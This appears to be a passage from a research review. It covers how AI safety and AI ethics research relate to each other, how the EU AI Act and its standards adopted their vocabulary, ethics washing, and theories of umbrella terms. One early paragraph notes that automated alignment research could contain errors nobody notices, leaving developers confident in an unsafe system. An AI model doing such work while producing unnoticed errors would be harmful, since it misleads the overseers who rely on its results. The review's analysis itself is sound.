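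For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, which together covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on three of them no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. However, the agents could learn from each result and their score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. Still, explainable AI could rarely have made such a comparison, which was possible here because all the methods faced the same tests.

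The researchers chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They left out scalable oversight because it was too hard to supervise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the important work in alignment is also hard to supervise. Automated research on such problems could contain errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system.

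Without a benchmark, researchers have to rely on judgement, and their judgements often differ. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement reached 68% among judgements made with strong confidence.

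The final benchmark has 92 pairs whose scores differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree on 77% of them, though the estimate is rough because many of the pairs combine scores from different people. It also overstates how much safety researchers agree in general, because the benchmark includes only the clearest cases. The best AI model at the time scored 60%.

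Low agreement may reflect the difficulty of judging research in general as much as anything specific to safety. The proposals came from one model and may have been close in quality. Reviewers in established fields also disagree. When the NeurIPS conference sent some of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about 23% of the papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Machine learning researchers can tolerate this disagreement because a benchmark often shows later which method works. Researchers in scalable oversight have less evidence of this kind to settle their disagreements.

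## Have the labels divided researchers into separate communities?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers mostly with others in their own field, and few papers in either field discuss the other's ideas. But the figures usually quoted for this divide make it look larger than it is. They are also little evidence of whether the two fields use each other's methods, which matters more for cumulative research.

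### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published from 2020 to 2025. Nine cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers kept papers that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442 papers.

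Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of keywords it matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 counts as purely about safety, one that scores 0 counts as purely about ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". Authors get a combined score from all their papers in the collection.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorships were within one group. When they linked papers that had an author in common, 71.2% of the links joined papers from the same field. They conclude that the two communities are deeply insular.

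Roytburg and Miller's figures for safety papers don't fit this conclusion well. Only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers, so more than half led to the ethics side. They attribute such connections to a few people who work in both fields, yet by their own count, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) have mixed scores. A mixed score is easy to get, however. "Explainability" is on their safety list and "transparency" is on their ethics list, so an abstract with both words gives all its authors mixed scores.

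Vocabulary can also change with the audience. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* found that OpenAI used the language of ethics mostly in academic publications, and two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. A keyword count could therefore assign the same researcher to different communities depending on the paper.

### What happened to the mixed authors?

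Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. They don't explain how they counted links to mixed authors, but their other results strongly suggest that they didn't treat these authors as a separate group. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links go to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links go to other ethics researchers. These figures fit the 83.1% total if, out of 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each, which leaves no links to a separate mixed group.

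Roytburg and Miller also can't have left the mixed authors out. Without them, homophily would be 100%, because someone who has written only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. The shared paper would have to be both. Most likely, they put each mixed author on the side closer to that person's score. If so, the 83.1% includes many people who work on both subjects.

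The share of links that stay within a side is still much higher than the 51% or so expected if researchers on each side kept the same number of links but chose their partners at random. Roytburg and Miller also found that homophily was significantly higher than in both of their null models, one that shuffles the labels and one that rewires the links.

However, part of the difference comes from how they label authors, because a shared paper helps determine both co-authors' labels. Suppose everyone writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each is about safety or ethics, and people belong to the side with more of their papers. If two people share one paper, each has a 75% chance of ending up on that paper's side. Both end up on that side 56.25% of the time and on the other side 6.25% of the time, so homophily is 62.5% even though nobody prefers either side. Shuffling the labels removes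 this effect and gives about 50%. The real network probably contains some separation, since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, but a comparison with shuffled labels overstates it.

### Do a few people hold the fields together?

According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields. In the results section, the 5% refers to authors rather than papers, and the 85% refers to shortest paths, which are the smallest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

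| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths between the fields through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Paths between the fields through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics. A few authors have so many collaborators that they would appear on most paths however the researchers divided the network. Shuffling the labels lowers the figure for the top 5% by less than two percentage points.

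Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections are fragile, because no paths go through the top 1% after they remove the 100 authors with the most links. But this also happens in both randomised networks. Removing 400 authors did raise homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that the best-connected authors are more likely than others to work across the divide.

The distances between researchers give weaker evidence of separation. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9% of pairs with one ethics researcher and one safety researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. Such a chain connects 23.6% of pairs within safety but only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

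### Who discusses the other field?

Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers read. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, to see whether they discussed the other field. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the researchers expanded an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individuals, including preprints.

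A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. "Engagement" measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. "Integration" measures how far it brings their concerns together. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high sorts the papers into four categories.

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
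|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, the model classified 95.4% of papers as disengagement. Of the other 163, it classified 72 as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. It also classified 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers as never referring to the other field. Safety papers mention ethics more often, but ethics papers are more likely to challenge safety research directly, for example by arguing that fears about future catastrophes distract from harms that AI already causes.

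Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores on 272 papers, including every paper it had first placed in the three rare categories and 100 randomly chosen disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive, which raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

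The later figures overstate the model's reliability because the researchers had seen its arguments by then, so the exact number of bridging papers is uncertain. The main result is more certain, because even if the model wrongly placed about 100 of the remaining papers (3%) under disengagement, more than 92% would still belong there.

The disengagement between AI safety and AI ethics may not be deliberate. A paper on fairer loan decisions, for example, may have no reason to mention superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nevertheless describe the disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. They also don't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, such as language processing and computer vision, whose researchers may discuss each other's work just as rarely.

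The scale is especially unhelpful for judging cumulative research. A paper that uses the other field's techniques "purely as methodology" scores only 2 for integration. An ethics paper that used a safety researcher's tool to find bias in a model, without discussing AI safety as a field, would therefore count as disengaged, even though such borrowing would show one field building on the other's results.

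Different conferences and methods could account for much of the lack of engagement between safety and ethics researchers. Silva found that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, while the three ethics conferences published only 63 of them. Nearly all the safety papers (93.8%) relied on automated measurements, compared with 68.5% of the ethics papers. Ethics researchers more often studied people, audits or systems already in use. A researcher who interviews people about an automated benefits system may have little use for a new jailbreak score, whatever they think of safety research.

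### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared what the papers were about. They drew up lists of risks and remedies for each field, and one of them labelled every paper's title and abstract using both lists. Nobody checked these labels independently, but the overlaps they found are plausible.

| Problem | Typical concern in AI ethics | Typical concern in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Learning human values | Finding out what different people value | Learning values from demonstrations or feedback |
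| Opaque models | Explanations that people can act on | Monitoring and controlling a model's behaviour |
| Flawed benchmarks | Whether outcomes are fair | Whether tests reveal misuse, poor performance or uncontrollable capabilities |
| Changes in data | Whether a model stays fair | Whether a model keeps performing well |
| Weak governance | Who is accountable or liable | Whether systems stay robust and reliable |

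Human values are the most direct point of contact between the fields. Reward modelling comes up in 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, but in only 10% of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers apply methods from safety research to ethical questions, such as whose values a system should follow. Some confrontational papers express doubt that disputed values can be combined into a single target.

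Papers that discuss both fields' concerns are almost never about technical robustness. About 20% of disengaged papers cover robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational papers do. At the same rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would have covered it. Both fields do study parts of the problem, and FAccT and AIES have published work on jailbreaks and on keeping models fair when data change.

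This gap could matter because safeguards can interfere with one another, which a researcher who tests only one safeguard could miss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Weidinger and colleagues, who reported that methods for making language models less toxic had biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making learning both robust and private is harder than achieving either property alone.

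Papers that cover both fields also tend to describe harms without working on remedies. About 47% of the bridging papers discuss discrimination, exclusion or toxicity as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. But papers in all three rare categories are less likely than disengaged papers to offer fairness methods. These differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

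### How a field can be connected and divided

Studies within AI ethics describe the field as well connected. In *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025) analysed 6,084 journal articles and found that 90% of the institutions and 94% of the countries on their map belonged to one connected network.

This is compatible with strong homophily, which depends on the proportion of links that cross between groups. Suppose two groups of 50 researchers have 100 co-authorships inside each group and one between them. If everyone within each group is connected, that one link joins all 100 people into a single network, even though more than 99% of the links stay within a group.

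Qiu and colleagues' map shows both patterns. Its modularity, a measure of how clearly a network divides into clusters, was 0.76, above the 0.3 threshold they use for a distinct division. They removed weaker links to make the map easier to read, which may have made the clusters look more separate.

Qiu and colleagues' citation data suggest that ideas spread between the communities more than collaborations do. The five authors most often cited alongside others in AI ethics articles include Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, both prominent in the history of AI safety. Bostrom also had the highest score for connecting otherwise separate parts of the literature. Some of these citations may be critical or polite, but they show that at least two people associated with safety are well known in AI ethics. The collection includes many journals in medicine, education and philosophy, so the same may not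 be true of FAccT.

AI ethics is also divided internally. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) compared research on equity at fairness conferences with research from human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use technology. The fairness papers had 311 authors and the HCI papers had 538, but only six people appeared in both groups. The fairness researchers concentrated on building algorithms and frameworks. The review suggests that the differences may be intentional because the conferences serve different audiences. The small overlap may overstate the division, since the review covered only one topic and many authors may have written only one of the papers.

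Geography also divides researchers. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) covers 692 papers on bias in AI by 2,502 authors. Of these papers, 48.7% had a first author in the United States, and collaboration between countries was mainly among the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. Researchers in Africa, Latin America and South Asia had few links to this group. American dominance was greatest in general fairness research, which supplies definitions and benchmarks to other areas such as healthcare. A definition that suits American institutions could therefore spread to places where it fits badly.

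Shrestha and colleagues searched mainly English-language databases, which probably exaggerates the imbalance. Still, researchers who all use the word "fairness" can be as disconnected from one another as researchers who use different labels, and merging safety and ethics under a new name would not connect researchers in Nepal with those in California.

### Has the separation wasted effort?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who keep to separate agendas may rediscover each other's ideas without citing them, though they give no example. Roytburg and Miller point out that accountability in ethics and scalable oversight in safety both deal with human supervision of complex systems, but they don't identify any duplicated result. Mechanistic interpretability may be a case of rediscovery, since it developed in parallel with older work on similar questions. However, that divide was among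 interpretability researchers, not between safety and ethics.

There is no well-documented case of the safety–ethics divide causing duplicated work. This is weak evidence that none exists, because few people have looked for one. A convincing case would need a result from one field, a later equivalent from the other, and evidence that the second group didn't know about the earlier result. A shared aim isn't enough. Ethics researchers developed model cards, which describe a model and how well it performs, while safety researchers use safety cases, which argue that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Both help outsiders judge a system, but neither can replace the other.

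AI ethics and AI safety researchers also appear to borrow from each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both groups explain models with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that affected the output, and with counterfactual explanations. Both also use autoencoders, which compress data into a simpler form, though ethics researchers look for bias in the result and safety researchers look for concepts they can interpret. In 2025 AIES published a paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi on what counts as an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, a subject that developed mostly in safety research.

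When both fields reach the same conclusion, the duplicated effort can still add evidence. Eriksson and colleagues, writing in ethics, found that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Levinstein and Herrmann, writing in safety, found that a tool for detecting whether a model believes a sentence might be detecting something else, such as the word "not". The two papers support a general worry about measurement with different evidence, so a reader who knew both would have more reason to take it seriously. But most papers in each field never mention the other field, so few researchers are likely to put such findings together.

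### The arguments over bridging

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to cooperate much more. They suggest using mechanistic interpretability to audit systems for the harms that ethics researchers study, and using ethics researchers' methods of consulting the public to decide which values scalable oversight should protect. They also propose benchmarks that require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Test suites such as DecodingTrust already cover both but score them separately. A joint requirement would make it harder for a developer to improve one by worsening the other.

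Some of the resistance to working together comes from disagreement about priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model. Working together might ease the complaint about vagueness, because both sides would have to specify what they want. It would do less to settle the dispute over money and talent, since a joint project still has to divide its budget.

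Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on shared problems but not necessarily a merger of the communities. They argue that separate groups can pursue different lines of research without compromising them to reach agreement. Confrontation can also be useful because it exposes assumptions about which evidence counts and who has the authority to judge it. A critic who depends on a safety laboratory for data and co-authors may find it harder to say that the laboratory is working on the wrong problem.

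This is a good argument for keeping different methods and institutions, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the other side publishes, because diversity helps a field only if somebody compares the results. Researchers can do that by citing, testing and criticising one another's work, without having to write papers together.

Roytburg and Miller go further, proposing that conferences create joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together and that use reviewers from both backgrounds. These reviewers could help by identifying earlier work that the authors had missed. The co-authorship rule is riskier because it would automatically reduce homophily, even if the new co-authors contributed only their names.

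## Have laws, standards and companies adopted the frameworks?

Governments have written much of the frameworks' vocabulary into laws and standards, but those laws and standards rarely name a research method or benchmark. Companies widely use a few research products, including SHAP and model cards, but developers' safety policies for their most advanced models draw little on the pillars of trustworthy AI.

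### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines influenced the AI Act. More than 350 organisations helped pilot the assessment list based on the group's seven requirements. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act included five requirements derived from the guidelines, covering data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and security. The Commission left out some of the group's other principles because it considered them too vague, too hard to put into practice or already covered elsewhere.

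The Act became law in 2024. Its most detailed rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Data quality and governance (Article 10), alongside existing privacy law |
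| Transparency | Documentation (Article 11), event logs (Article 12) and information for the organisations that use the system (Article 13) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No direct duty |
| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17) and an assessment before sale |

The full list of seven principles appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* calls them "non-binding", with developers asked to apply them "when possible". Another recital, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 7*, says that the high-risk rules should take the guidelines into account. The parts that didn't become duties are mostly in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, on voluntary codes of conduct, which companies can use to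 commit to saving energy or building a more diverse development team.

Fairness lost the most in this process. The binding rules address it mainly through the data developers use, but postprocessing, the fairness method with the best experimental support, adjusts a model's decisions. Developers may still use postprocessing, but the listed duties don't direct them to it.

### The missing standards

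The Act sets general goals and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one of these standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume its system meets the corresponding legal requirement.

The standards are very late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted an exceptional fast track. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft that does well in consultation can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with any comments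 in the next version.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It entered into force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month.

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company governs, documents and controls the development of its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but how accurate or robust a system has to be is left to later standards.

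Even the harmonised standards may contain few numbers. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research centre, says standards may not be able to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says they should instead require each company to show that its chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate. This allows for differences between uses, but two companies could both comply while reporting results that can't be compared. More specific standards for language processing and computer vision were in preparation and could make results more comparable.

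The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that missing standards were one reason for the amendments to the Act that Parliament approved in June 2026. Most high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time.

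Who writes the standards is also disputed. A complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency of the process and the mix of experts on the committee. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The committee's decisions matter because choosing how to test for bias partly determines what the law means by bias.

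### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001

It is harder to tell how many organisations use NIST's framework, because it is voluntary and NIST doesn't certify anyone, so there is no register of users. The best evidence that it matters comes from US state law. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence. Such laws give companies a reason to say they follow NIST's framework, whether or not they change what they do.

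Adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023, is easier to track because outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate covers a company's management system, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews, but does not show that a model passed any particular test.

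Raza and colleagues point out that neither framework typically prescribes a unified set of metrics. An organisation can therefore adopt both without using any results from research on fairness or explanation.

The two frameworks don't fit neatly with the EU's AI Act either. In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, said that existing standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, do not match the Act's list of quality management duties. A deeper reason, according to JRC, is that international standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects disabled applicants would do them serious harm but might hardly affect the employer's objectives. A company with an ISO certificate would therefore have to consider a different set of risks to comply with the Act.

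Some public bodies name specific methods. Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute describes LIME and SHAP among the ways to explain a decision. Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, goes further by combining governance principles with software tests. It uses SHAP for explanations and the toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn for fairness. Linking principles to tests in this way is close to what a pillar framework would need to do to bring research into practice.

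New York City's rules on hiring software require auditors to divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The idea comes from US employment guidelines of 1978, which long predate research on fair machine learning. Employers must publish the results, but Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Since employers largely decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them, the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law.

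### Toolkits and downloads

IBM released AIF360 in 2018 to collect fairness metrics and methods in one package, and Microsoft started Fairlearn for a similar purpose. SHAP is far more popular than either, with millions of downloads a month from the main repository of Python software.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Many companies' servers reinstall every package each time they test a program, so one team that runs 50 tests a day for 20 days would add 1,000 downloads, five times as many as 200 teams that each install the package once. Other software also installs SHAP automatically, so some people who download it may never run it. Counts can also understate use, because a large company may download one copy and share it internally. Above all, download counts don't measure whether anybody read an explanation or changed a decision because of it.

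Interviews are more informative. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common way to calculate it. Most deployments served engineers who were debugging a model, not the people affected by its decisions. SHAP is therefore used outside research, but mostly not for the kind of transparency that the frameworks call for.

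### Model cards and datasheets

Model cards are probably the best example of a research product that became normal practice. Mitchell and colleagues presented them at the FAT* conference in 2019 and wanted them to cover a model's limits and its performance for different groups. The year before, Gebru and colleagues had proposed datasheets, which do a similar job for datasets. The idea also reached EU law. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 165* mentions "model and data cards" as examples of industry best practice, but in a passage about voluntary codes for systems that are not high-risk.

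Many of these documents leave out the most useful information. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Most models with many downloads had a card. Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but most often left blank the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. Dataset cards follow the same pattern. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 of them on the site and found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The section on what to consider before using the data had the least content.

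These studies measure whether developers filled in a section, not whether what they wrote was true or whether anyone used it. They also cover only shared models and datasets, and the largest companies keep many of theirs private. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, is a better source for those companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions and the companies covered may explain some of the fall, but the scores give no sign that disclosure is becoming more complete.

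### What companies study and what they promise

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, looked at over 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations. They found that most AI companies did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Leading companies dominated conventional AI research but published much less than leading universities on these topics, and company patents rarely cited research on them.

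That is evidence of a weak link between research and products, but patents are an imperfect guide because a company can use a fairness toolkit or write a model card without patenting anything. Counting peer-reviewed articles also misses the preprints and web pages where companies publish much of their safety research. Ahmed and colleagues also did not count alignment research, which includes training on human preferences, a method that companies did use in their main products.

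*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. It found that corporate research increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing, and paid less attention to bias and other problems in deployed systems.

The companies' policies for their most capable models show the same preference. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI that can improve itself. Fairness, privacy and explainability are not among its main categories. This shows that the pillars don't structure these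 policies, but it doesn't prove that the companies neglect those subjects, since they cover some of them in other documents.

The EU then took up this newer vocabulary. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety and security framework covering risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the European Parliament briefing, as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models and was pointing developers to the code instead. European rules therefore draw on the expert group's pillars for high-risk systems, but for the most capable models they draw on something much closer to the companies' own safety policies.

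### Common practice or ethics washing?

Supporters could reasonably say that the frameworks consolidated practice even where they did not consolidate research. Companies across the EU will have to meet one set of duties, many of which come from a single list. Auditors in different countries can use the same ISO standard, and developers recognise a model card. So far, though, the agreement is mostly about which subjects to cover and which documents to produce, and has not extended to how well a system must perform.

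Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the EU expert group, criticized the guidelines more harshly as soon as they came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called his own group's work "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. Haggstrom (2019), who had helped him draft passages that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

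*No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports the evidence behind the charge. Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies and three from industry associations, while only four were specialists in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando were responsible for drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI that is not identified as AI. Industry members pressed the group to remove the term "red lines", and it does not appear in the final text. The group had also suspended its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which gave companies more time without binding rules.

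Academics as well as industry pushed for cuts. A section on long-term risks, including AI that escapes human control, shrank to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group.

The best reply to the charge is that the guidelines did not prevent regulation, even if companies hoped they would. The AI Act brought back much of what the group had deleted. It bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Only autonomous weapons are missing, because the Act does not cover military uses. The 2026 amendments added further bans, which took effect on 2 December.

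They may still have gained time, as the high-risk rules will not fully apply until more than nine years after the guidelines. But the ethical debate explains only part of that wait, because much of the recent delay comes from the standards. Nobody can say how quickly the EU would have legislated without the guidelines, which could even have sped up the process by giving the Commission a list to start from. Some of the experts complained that the Commission had used their work too little. In 2020 two of the group's ethicists wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission's plans for regulation showed it had not listened to them.

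In an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also rejects the label itself, calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he argues, only people can be trustworthy. The objection fits the everyday meaning of the word but is weaker against ISO's definition, under which a system is trustworthy if it verifiably meets people's expectations, as a bridge can. The objection is stronger when a company uses the label to win the kind of trust people would give a person.

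Yet he never rejected the whole project. In the same extract he calls the guidelines the best in the world, and in an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) he said that the basic European idea was exactly right. An independent comparison supports his view of their quality, though it measures breadth. Clarke drew up 50 principles from 30 earlier documents, and the guidelines covered 37 of these principles, the only respectable score by mid-2019. A broad document can still be useful to a company that wants to put off regulation.

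van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, describes a further disagreement among academics. Some would replace ethics with other tools, while others warn against treating an attack on ethics washing as an attack on ethics in general. The history of the red lines favours the second group, since it was the ethicists who wanted firm limits and the lack of legal force that made them easy to remove.

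## Did the labels cause the progress or the fragmentation?

The labels probably caused little of the progress or the fragmentation. Most of the methods that researchers have clearly improved are older than the frameworks that list them, and progress depended more on having a precisely defined problem and a trusted test than on the field's name. The labels had more effect on conferences, jobs and funding, which may have helped the research indirectly.

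### What theories of umbrella terms predict

Broad terms have risen and fallen in other fields. Hirsch and Levin (1999), in *Umbrella Advocates Versus Validity Police*, traced the history of "organizational effectiveness", once a leading concept in organisation studies. Researchers were excited about it at first, then critics challenged its validity, and others tried to organise it into types. The concept eventually collapsed, although research on its components still thrives. A nearly identical concept, organisational "performance", seems to have replaced it. Hirsch and Levin expect critics to challenge every umbrella term, but say some may become coherent or stay in dispute instead of collapsing.

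Much of this fits AI. Critics have attacked both "explainable AI" and "trustworthy AI" as confused, and "friendly AI" gave way to "alignment", a new name for much the same problem. The sequence fits less well, because the EU's expert group published its seven requirements along with the label, not in response to years of criticism. None of the major labels has collapsed, though ten years may be too short to tell.

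The theory is hard to refute because it allows almost any outcome. Its more useful prediction is that terms are less vulnerable to academic criticism when practitioners support them. "Trustworthy AI" should therefore survive such criticism for as long as regulators keep using the term.

Hirsch and Levin also expect umbrella terms to arise most often in fields without a theoretical consensus. If they are right, fragmentation produces vague labels, so finding the two together doesn't show that the labels caused the fragmentation.

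Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, describe umbrella terms as links between researchers who want money and policymakers who want useful research. They are less concerned with whether a term is coherent. Their main example is nanotechnology. The scanning tunnelling microscope, which won a Nobel Prize in 1986, now counts among the field's highlights. Its inventors presented it as surface science and did not use the word "nanotechnology". The label took off in 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Other countries joined a funding race, and research centres changed their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010, of which 142 were still active.

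On this theory, a label attracts money and institutions, its supporters claim older results for it, and policymakers later demand relevance. All three have happened in AI. DARPA's 2016 call drew money and institutions to "explainable AI", roughly as the American initiative did for nanotechnology. Surveys of "trustworthy AI" included older work on privacy and robustness, and governments renamed their AI safety institutes to suit new priorities.

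AI also resembles sustainability research, where Rip and Voß found "sustainability science", "earth system science" and "global change research" competing for the same role without a winner. But they say little about whether research under a label gets better, and their theory rests on two cases, from fields in which both of them had worked.

Psychologists diagnose the problem more narrowly, as two fallacies about names. In the jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, people assume that two things are the same because they share a name. In the jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, people assume that two things differ because their names do. The jingle fallacy should lead to false comparisons, and there are many opportunities for these in AI. For example, "safety score" means three different things on three benchmarks, and a "better aligned" chatbot may just be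 one that people like more.

The jangle fallacy, treating one thing as several because it has several names, should lead to duplicated work. However, there is no well-documented case of this from either the many names for equalized odds or the split between AI ethics and AI safety. The jingle fallacy, treating different things as the same because they share a name, therefore fits the evidence best of these ideas. But the confusion comes mostly from terms like "transparency" and "safety score", and would remain if everyone agreed on a single umbrella label.

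### Differential privacy

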